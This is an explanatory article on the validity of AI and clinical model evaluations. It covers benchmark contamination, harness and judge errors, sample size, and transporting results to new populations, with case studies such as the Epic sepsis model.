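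Copying is the easiest of these faults to prevent. Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the repair. To address the other faults, OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Writing new tasks costs more than collecting old repairs, but the tests can then check what the task description specifies.

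### Repeated use of the same test

A test can become misleading even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores them on the same 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 points. If the chance errors are independent across versions, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard errors above the true value on average, or 73.6%. Its expected score on a fresh test is still 70%. This is regression to the mean again, with the developer selecting the highest scorer instead of the lowest.

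Years of competition on the same few benchmarks have mostly not inflated the scores, although researchers expected them to. Liao and colleagues report little or no such overfitting on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, the reading test SQuAD and more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, even after a decade of use in some cases. One possible reason is that similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chance differences in score to select for. Most of the evidence comes from classification, and Liao and colleagues suspect that tests in which models predict quantities may be more vulnerable.

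This finding may not apply to current language models, whose developers can do much more than pick the best of several versions. They can train on artificial questions resembling those in a benchmark, or adapt a model to the benchmark's answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and tests two models on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions of them, known as MaxxBench. On the modified tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

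These drops are consistent with tuning to the original tasks, but the modified tasks may also have been harder, and the experiment can't separate tuning from memorisation. A safer practice is to develop a model on one set of questions and save another for a single final test. Public leaderboards make this difficult, because anyone can keep submitting new versions.

### Prompts, tools and attempts

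When two models take the same test under different conditions, any difference in conditions is a confounder. Prompt wording is the best-known example. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites research in which small formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another study, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the seemingly human-like preferences that GPT models had shown about moral dilemmas.

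Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running OpenAI's gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

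Test results now depend more on the tools a model uses. An AI agent works through a *scaffold*, the software that gives it instructions and lets it run programs or edit files. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Either difference could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

The number of attempts also affects scores. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.5⁴), so comparing one model's best of four with another's single attempt would be meaningless. Limits on output length also affect scores, as with the unfinished answers in *MamaReason*.

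The company that hosts a model can affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, and one ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers if they persisted after several retries, so unreliable hosts scored lower than they would have under its usual rules. New models had more of these problems than established ones, so an evaluator who tests a model in its first week may underestimate it.

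Outsiders often can't tell which of these differences explains a discrepancy between two reported scores. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected the evaluation settings but could not identify the cause, partly because evaluators often do not publish their prompts and temperatures.

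The remedy is to run both models in the same *harness*, the software that administers a test, with the same tools and limits, and to publish the settings. The harness also needs a version number. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Anyone who compared an older model's January score with a newer model's March score would have credited the newer model with some of the gain from the upgrade. Epoch AI's main graph therefore shows only results from the new version onwards.

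A company may update a model without notice while keeping its public name, so researchers should record the exact version and, if possible, rerun the older model alongside the newer one. Using several prompts for both models also helps, because a single prompt may suit one of them better.

A common harness may lower the score of a model that works best with its own company's tools. Epoch AI considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do.

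### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Difficult tests are especially prone to wrong answer keys, because few people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check each question and answer. The specialists passed 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight language models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. The reviewers also consulted answers from language models, so they may have been less likely to notice mistakes that the models shared.

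FrontierMath also contained errors. Epoch AI first rechecked a random sample of its problems and found errors in about 1 in 20, but a later audit addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the ranking stayed much the same. The errors had therefore made models look worse at mathematics without greatly distorting the comparison between them.

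If a share *e* of the answers in a test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model can score at most 1 − *e*, unless it matches some of the wrong answers. Epoch AI divides old FrontierMath scores by this maximum when combining results from many benchmarks. With an error rate of 43%, a score of 40% becomes 0.40 / 0.57, or about 70%.

Automatic checks can also count failures as successes. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test. Running a do-nothing agent takes little effort and can catch this kind of fault before a benchmark is published.

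Many tests with free-text answers use a second language model as the judge. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compared the benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, with GPT-5 mini on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Switching to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking of five leading models and put Gemini 3 Pro first.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the benchmark was at fault. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected a correct answer because a fraction was simplified differently.

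These errors did not affect all models equally. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher. Random mistakes at the same rate for every model would mostly blur the differences between models, but uneven errors like these could create a difference or hide one. The audit covered only cases where the two judges disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake they both made.

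Evaluators can check a judge by having people grade a random sample of the same answers, including ones the judge marked correct, and reporting how well their grades match the judge's. The statistic should correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. Caban found no such statistic in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents, though the papers were chosen to illustrate particular problems, not at random.

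Publishing each model's answer to every question would help others find faults in a benchmark, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues. For instance, if strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Publishing this data conflicts with keeping questions private, but a benchmark's owners could run the analysis themselves.

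### How many questions a comparison needs

Even a fair, clean and correctly graded test may have too few questions. Suppose model A answers 147 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly (74.2%) and model B answers 159 (80.3%), a difference of 6.1 points. If the two models had answered separate random sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.742 × 0.258 / 198 + 0.803 × 0.197 / 198) = 0.042

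A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it would run from −2.2 to 14.3 points. The data would be compatible with A being slightly better than B.

But the models answered the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Suppose B alone was right on 20 questions and A alone on 8. As in McNemar's test, only these 28 questions contribute to the difference. The standard error is now

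√(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)² / 198) / 198 = 0.026

and the interval runs from 0.9 to 11.2 points. This excludes zero, so B probably is better at questions of this kind. The gain in precision comes from the models finding many of the same questions hard. If their errors were unrelated, pairing would make almost no difference.

Running a model many times on each question reduces the effect of random variation in its answers, but neither this nor generating more variants of a GSM8K problem is a substitute for adding more questions. Singh therefore used the task, not each of its 16 answers, as the unit when calculating confidence intervals.

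Measuring small differences between models requires very large tests. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a benchmark needs about 3,800 questions to measure the difference in their scores to within 1 percentage point either way. Test size matters more as the leading models' scores get closer. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separated the best models.

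## Generalising a test result to a defined population

A developer can measure a model's accuracy on a test very precisely by including enough questions. The result may apply to some other questions, texts or patients but not to others. The full set of cases to which a conclusion is meant to apply is its *target population*, and most benchmarks do not state one.

Clinical researchers define the target population before a trial starts, for example by disease, country or type of health insurance. Elangovan and colleagues contrast this practice with GLUE, a widely used set of language tests. Nobody has defined the larger body of text that GLUE represents, so it is impossible to decide whether a new text belongs to it. If a model with a high GLUE score does badly on a company's emails, calling the emails "out of distribution" does not explain the failure until someone defines the population and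 identifies a difference that affects the model's answers.

Even for a task as narrow as classifying film reviews on the website IMDB, the developer must define the population by deciding which languages to include and whether the model should also handle spoken opinions or restaurant reviews. Elangovan and colleagues recommend defining the population before collecting any data, because it determines which texts to collect.

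International guidelines for clinical trials require researchers to define an *estimand*, the exact quantity a study will estimate. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) adapt this idea to model evaluation. They propose that evaluators state the population, how they obtain and clean the data (including how they handle missing or disputed labels), how they score each case, and how they combine the scores.

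If a hospital tests a model on a random sample of its own notes, statistics alone can extend the result to the rest of those notes. Extending it to all the hospitals in the region, including this one, requires further assumptions. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, call this *generalising*, because the population studied lies inside the target population. They call it *transporting* when the population studied lies at least partly outside the target, as when the hospital's result is applied abroad.

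### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a method for extending a result from tested questions to untested ones of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Evaluators often report the two as a single accuracy figure.

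Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model gets the same 75 right every time. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 75%, with no uncertainty. But if the 100 questions are a sample from a larger population, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on that population runs from about 66.5% to 83.5%. A second model that always gets 80 right is better on this benchmark. If it gets 15 questions right that the first model gets wrong, and the first gets 10 right that the second gets wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy on the population runs from −4.8 to 14.8 points, so the second model may be no better on the population.

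Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's online summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues used generalised linear mixed models, an established statistical technique. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

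log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *p* is the probability that a language model answers a question correctly, *a* is the language model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, so the analyst can calculate the expected accuracy on questions that nobody has written. The method gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages did, but it relies on more assumptions about the questions.

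Uncertainty in a test result can come from differences between questions or from inconsistent answers to the same question. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Accuracy varied more between questions on the table task, while models were less consistent on repeated questions in the logic task. Repeated runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task.

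A weakness of generalized accuracy is that the population of "similar questions" is imaginary. Experts wrote the GPQA Diamond questions rather than drawing them at random from a larger list. At best, the estimate applies to the questions the same experts would have produced if they had kept writing. The questions working scientists ask a model could be quite different.

### The probability that a repeated study would agree

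*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) applies similar reasoning to comparisons of several models. It defines external validity as the probability that two independent, equal-sized repetitions of a study would give results within a chosen tolerance of each other.

The researcher first separates *fixed factors*, which stay the same in both repetitions, from *random factors*, over which the conclusion should generalise. In one example, three language models each receive a chess position and must find the move that gives checkmate. The number of solved examples in the prompt is a fixed factor, and the position is a random one. In the ranking for each position, the models that find the move share first place and the others share second.

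The researcher then chooses a *kernel*, a rule that scores how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical ones. The choice depends on the research question. One kernel compares only which models came top, another compares the position of a single model, and a third compares the whole order. From these scores the researcher calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the distance between two repetitions:

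MMD² = average similarity within the first repetition + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and exactly one of them solves each position. The kernel is 1 if the same model solves both positions in a pair and 0 otherwise. If A solves a share *p* of positions in one repetition and *q* in the other, the formula reduces to 2(*p* − *q*)². Shares of 70% and 50% give 0.08. A squared tolerance of 0.1 would allow this difference, and any other up to about 22 percentage points.

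Matteucci and Neumann prove that a study reaches the desired level of validity if its number of conditions, *n*, satisfies

*n* ≥ 2(1 − k̄) / ((1 − α) ε²)

Here k̄ is the average similarity between the results of two randomly chosen conditions, α is the desired probability of agreement, and ε² is the squared tolerance. If k̄ is 0.9, α is 95% and ε² is 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 40, so a researcher would need at most 40 conditions.

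The true requirement is often much lower. In the two-model example, an average similarity of 0.9 means that one model wins about 95% of the positions and, by direct calculation, nine positions would be enough. Matteucci and Neumann also provide a tighter estimate. Because the discrepancy between repetitions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, researchers can run a small pilot study, fit this curve and read off the size they need. In a simulated study of ways to convert categories into numbers, a pilot with 20 datasets gave an estimate of 13. The results from all 40 datasets supported this, giving a probability of agreement of 97.5%.

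They also applied the method to BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark with results for 55 language models, including GPT-3. After discarding models and conditions with many missing results, they kept 45 models and 24 combinations of a task and a number of solved examples. The random factor was the subtask, so the analysis measured whether other subtasks of the same task would give a similar comparison. Validity generally rose with more subtasks and a looser tolerance, and it depended on the choice of kernel.

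In some cases the validity was close to 100% no matter how few subtasks the study used. This can happen when most models fail most subtasks, because they then tie in every repetition. Such a result is perfectly repeatable but does not show which model is better. Missing results may also have affected the figures, since Matteucci and Neumann assigned them the worst rank.

Both repetitions draw on the same pool of conditions, which is a more basic limit. In Elangovan and colleagues' email example, kernel external validity would be high for new samples from organisations A and B, but the ranking could reverse at a third company. Matteucci and Neumann acknowledge that their estimates apply to unseen conditions only if the pool represents the population of interest. Much of what Matteucci and Neumann measure would fall under statistical conclusion validity in Cook and Campbell's scheme.

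### Adjusting a score for a different mix of cases

If the target population contains the same types of case in different proportions, evaluators can adjust the score. Suppose a model reads doctors' notes and records whether the patient smokes. It is right on 95% of easy notes and 60% of hard ones. At a hospital where four-fifths of the notes are easy, its accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

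At a hospital where only 30% are easy, it is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

The model's accuracy falls by 17.5 points although it handles each type of note exactly as well as before. In general,

target accuracy = Σ (share of each type in the target population × accuracy on that type)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. This calculation is called *standardisation*, and demographers have used it for over a century.

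The mix can also determine which of two models is better. Binette and Reiter give an example from a benchmark that tests whether models follow formatting instructions.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7b | 88% | 36% |
| Mistral 7b | 80% | 45% |

If half the questions are easy, Mistral scores 62.5% and Llama 62%. Llama scores higher if more than about 53% are easy. The benchmark also has a third, even harder group of questions, which Binette and Reiter left out because open models did so badly on it.

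Changing the mix of questions in a test can reverse the ranking of two models only if each does better than the other on some kinds of question. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared older models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, with three weightings of the subjects. One weighted all subjects equally, another weighted them by their number of questions, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed but the ranking did not, and the leading model stayed between 9.8 and 10.7 points ahead of the second-placed model.

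Standardisation can also correct for lost test items, which resemble patients who drop out of a trial. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on questions rewritten in different styles. Some questions produced no usable rewrite, and the success rate of rewriting varied with difficulty, so the new test could have contained too many easy questions. The researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and gave each group the weight it had in the original test.

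The adjusted estimate is less precise when the test has few cases of a type that is common in the target population. Suppose the first hospital tested 800 easy notes and 200 hard ones. The estimate of 70.5% for the second hospital then has a margin of error of about 4.8 points, because it depends heavily on the 200 hard notes. A random sample of 1,000 notes from the second hospital would reduce the margin to about 2.8 points.

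### Why the adjustment is harder for free text

Standardisation requires the model's accuracy on each type of case to be the same in both populations, although the mix of types can differ. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption when it calculates "deployment-weighted" scores, which estimate how a model would do on the mix of prompts it receives in use.

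This is doubtful for the doctors' notes. "Hard" may mean unusual abbreviations at one hospital and contradictory statements at another, and a model could perform much better on one than the other. Evaluators can define narrower types, but the number of types grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a note contains abbreviations, produce 1,024 possible types, and many of these would have no cases in a 1,000-note test.

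People may also choose the wrong features. NIST found that the difficulty labels assigned by GPQA Diamond's question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* avoided this problem by measuring difficulty from the models' own scores. This method works for correcting a test whose answers are known, but a hospital that wants to avoid labelling its notes cannot use it, because it would need the correct answers to find out which notes are hard for models.

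The adjustment also requires the test to include every type of case in the target population. If all the tested notes are in English, reweighting the easy and hard ones will not show how the model handles notes in Polish. Even a random sample can miss rare cases. Binette and Reiter showed this with two models predicting average house values in 20,640 areas of California, each trained on a random sample of 2,000 areas. The typical error was about $200,000 for a simple linear model and $74,000 for a decision tree, yet the linear model had the lower cross-validation error in about 75% of repetitions. Most samples did not include the few unusual areas where the linear model made huge errors, with some predictions of minus several million dollars.

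Degtiar and Rose list a further assumption, that the treatment is the same in both populations. For a language model, this means using the same version, prompt, tools and scoring method. They note that most statistical corrections adjust only for differences between the people studied, and assume that the setting, treatment and measurements do not change the result.

A hospital with no labelled notes cannot test whether accuracy within each type carries over. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, describe a way to calculate how much an estimate would change if a similar assumption were wrong, and apply it to a model for patients with heart disease. A simple version for the notes would halve the odds of a correct answer within each type. Accuracy would fall from 95% to 90.5% on easy notes and from 60% to 42.9% on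 hard ones, and the estimate for the second hospital would fall from 70.5% to 57.1%. The hospital cannot tell from the data whether halving the odds is realistic, but it can decide whether it would still use the model at 57% accuracy.

### A diagram of how two populations differ

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers usually list threats to external validity without stating the assumptions they make to justify a generalisation. They developed diagrams that make these assumptions explicit.

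Suppose a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and doctors want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. A diagram can show this with three circles, for age, treatment and outcome. Arrows run from age to treatment and outcome, because older people seek treatment more often and have different outcomes. Another arrow runs from treatment to outcome. A square represents whatever makes the cities different, and its only arrow points to age.

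The missing arrow from the square to the outcome represents the assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If this is true, doctors can use the standardisation formula, which weights the effect at each age by New York's age distribution. If New Yorkers respond differently for some other reason, the diagram needs that arrow, and adjusting for age is not enough.

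Adjusting for the wrong factor can create an error. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill, which tends to rise with age, but not age itself, and found that New Yorkers have better language skills. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the treatment may work differently in New York. But if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn earlier, the average effect is the same, and adjusting for language skill would give the wrong answer. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim argue that researchers need to know why the populations differ, as well as by how much.

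The length of a doctor's note could mislead evaluators in the same way. Suppose 80% of the notes are easy at both hospitals, so the model's accuracy is 88% at both. At the first hospital, 10% of easy notes and 90% of hard notes are long, so the model gets about 71% of long notes right and 94% of short ones. At the second hospital, the software pastes standard text into many easy notes, so 70% of all notes are long. If the pasted text has no effect on the model, its accuracy there is still 88%, but adjusting the first hospital's result for length would give an estimate of about 78%.

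The adjustment changes again if the treatment affects the factor used for weighting. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a treatment alters a biological marker that affects a disease. The correct weights are then the shares of the new population that would have each level of the marker *after* treatment. Chatbot conversations raise a similar problem because a user's second message depends partly on the chatbot's first answer. Logs from an old chatbot may therefore not reflect the mix of messages a new one would receive. For example, if the new chatbot explains things more clearly, fewer users will ask it to clarify.

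Once researchers have drawn a diagram, they can use Pearl and Bareinboim's rules to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new population and, if so, which formula to use. They cannot use the rules to check whether the diagram is correct. If researchers know so little about the two populations that they must draw arrows from squares to every factor, the original experiment contributes nothing. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that the method requires considerable background knowledge, and that real studies also have small samples and measurement errors.

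For text, a diagram could include a note's language, length and abbreviations, but nobody has a complete list of the features that affect a large model's answers. An evaluator who leaves out a feature assumes, perhaps without realising it, that it makes no difference or is equally common in both populations.

Testing the model on cases from the target population avoids most of these assumptions. Degtiar and Rose write that the ideal clinical study would randomly sample people from the target population and then randomly assign their treatment, but that this is usually infeasible. A hospital can much more easily sample notes it already has on file. If it labelled 300 randomly chosen notes and the model got about 70% right, the margin of error would be roughly 5 percentage points either way. The result would apply to the notes on file, and the hospital would need to repeat the test if its patients,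 software or note-writing practices changed.

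## Evidence on performance outside the original test

A model may score lower at a second hospital because the patients differ, because the first score was too high, or because the two hospitals defined a correct answer differently. Studies of medical prediction models, many of them far simpler than language models, show that these explanations are hard to tell apart.

### Predicting remission in schizophrenia

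Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients would have no more than mild core symptoms after four weeks. They used data from five international drug trials, with outcomes for 1,513 patients and up to 217 pieces of information about each, such as age, blood tests and symptom ratings. Their main model was a form of regression.

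The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on patients who reached remission and its accuracy on those who did not. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Test | Average | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
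| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues describe the models as highly accurate within their own trial, but this is true only of the first row, where the models were tested on the same patients used to fit them. Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 appeared when the models were tested on other patients from the same trial. The likely cause is *overfitting*. With 217 predictors and between 99 and 481 patients per trial, a model can fit chance patterns that do not recur in other patients. The cross-validated score of 0.60 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 settings.

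Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the remaining fall, from 0.60 to 0.54. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the most useful information, or outcomes may depend on details of each trial. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer a simpler explanation, that most of the 217 predictors were useless and obscured the few that helped.

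To test this, they pooled patients from 18 trials and drew both the training and test patients at random from the pool, so differences between trials could not lower the score. The same kind of regression scored 0.58 with 33 predictors. When they added 184 columns of simulated data unrelated to the outcome, it scored 0.54, the same as Chekroud's models had scored on other trials. A combination of five kinds of model, using only the 33 predictors, scored 0.63 on patients from the pool and 0.68 on three trials not used to build it.

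This shows only that useless predictors could have caused the failure. For the regression, Chekroud's results are compatible with both the 0.58 and the 0.54 version. Hieronymus and colleagues also picked their 33 predictors partly because these had done well in earlier analyses, and all their trials tested risperidone or paliperidone, two closely related drugs. Still, their result undermines the claim that remission depends too much on context to be predicted elsewhere. So does *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, which reports models built on two groups of patients with psychosis, one of 594 and one of 323. Balanced accuracy for remission was 62.4% to 69% within the groups and 63.5% to 65.7% when each group's model was tested on the other group.

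### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals want early warning of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can quickly kill. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

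The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two AUCs measure different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one.

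The drop therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of definition and timing, and the published figures do not separate the two. The timing problem would have existed at the original hospitals too. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. A model can predict sepsis well from that order without giving anyone an early warning. This resembles the "label leakage" that Liao and colleagues count as an internal failure.

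The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies by hospital. In outside evaluations of the first version, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

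Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold in each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

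| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases starting in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

Performance did not generally drop this time from the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But all four systems had retrained the model on their own patients, so the study tested a method of building a model for each site, not whether one fixed model works everywhere. The second version outperformed the first on the same patients in all four systems, though the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local retraining.

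The thresholds did not transfer between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients have on arrival than those that develop during a long stay, which fits the last column of the table. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of cases (0.6 × 0.7).

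In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. That spread is almost as large as the one between Wong's four health systems. Anyone who compares published AUCs from two hospitals without checking the definitions could easily mistake a difference in labelling for a failure to generalise.

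### Clinical language models

Language models face the same problems, as well as changes in vocabulary. In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026) trained models to read short texts, typically seven words long, from death records and list the drugs involved. They used 35,433 records from 2020, keeping a fifth for testing, and an external test set of 3,335 records from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the macro-F1 score. F1 combines precision with *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a model finds, and macro-F1 averages it over the drug categories, so a rare drug counts as much as a common one.

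| Model | 2020 test records | 2023–24 records |
|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| BERT | 0.992 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.994 | 0.959 |
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.984 | 0.968 |

BERT and BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on hospital notes, scored almost the same on the first test, which used ordinary held-out data, but were 24 points apart on the later records. Qwen ranked last on the first test but came first by a small margin on the later records.

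Most of the counties in the outside set are in areas that the training data also covered, including Cook County, Los Angeles County and Connecticut, so the outside test mainly measured the effect of time. BioClinicalBERT's errors are consistent with this. It got 116 of the later records wrong, and 84 of those errors involved the catch-all category "Others", often because the model failed to recognise an unfamiliar drug name. Elangovan and colleagues would call this a failure of external validity, like that of the model that had learned "good" but was then tested on "heartwarming".

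Funnell and colleagues conclude that medical training matters for handling new data. Such training may explain why BioClinicalBERT did better than BERT, but Llama and Qwen, which are general-purpose models, handled new data just as well after training on the death records. Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, trained models to detect, in messages from people with HIV, what kept them from taking their medicine and how serious the risk was. General models beat those with medical training on the held-out test, perhaps because patients write differently from doctors.

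The scores of Ma's best models fell from 0.83 to 0.71 for the type of barrier and from 0.79 to 0.57 for the level of risk when the models were tested on messages from online forums and a Quebec community website. The new sources are one likely cause, since nearly all the website's messages were in French and had to be translated, whereas the training material was mostly English. The researchers also appear to have split their original data at random by sentence, so sentences from one person may be in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the original scores. The risk labels were also less reliable than the barrier labels, with a kappa between two annotators of 0.71, against 0.83 for barriers.

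Good average results can hide a dangerous weakness. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models trained to find 13 symptoms in clinical notes. The main test used patients with an implanted nerve stimulator, and a second used surgical patients. The largest model did well on most symptoms in both groups, but its sensitivity for suicidal thoughts was 1.00 in the first group and 0.80 in the second. Missing one in five notes that record suicidal thoughts would be serious, but the second group had only six patients, so the 0.80 could depend on a few notes about one person. The smallest model's sensitivity for suicidal thoughts rose from 0.30 to 0.50 between the same groups, which also suggests that the figures are unstable. The second group was not entirely new to the models either, because the training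 set included notes from two other surgical patients.

Accuracy dropped more for models that used brain scans. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*. Two of the studies trained models to diagnose Alzheimer's from scans, with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.97 on the original data. The first model, which sorted people into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups, fell to 0.89 and 0.86 on two outside datasets. Its developers had chosen which version to keep using the original test set, so the 0.94 was probably too high and some of the drop is not a failure to generalise.

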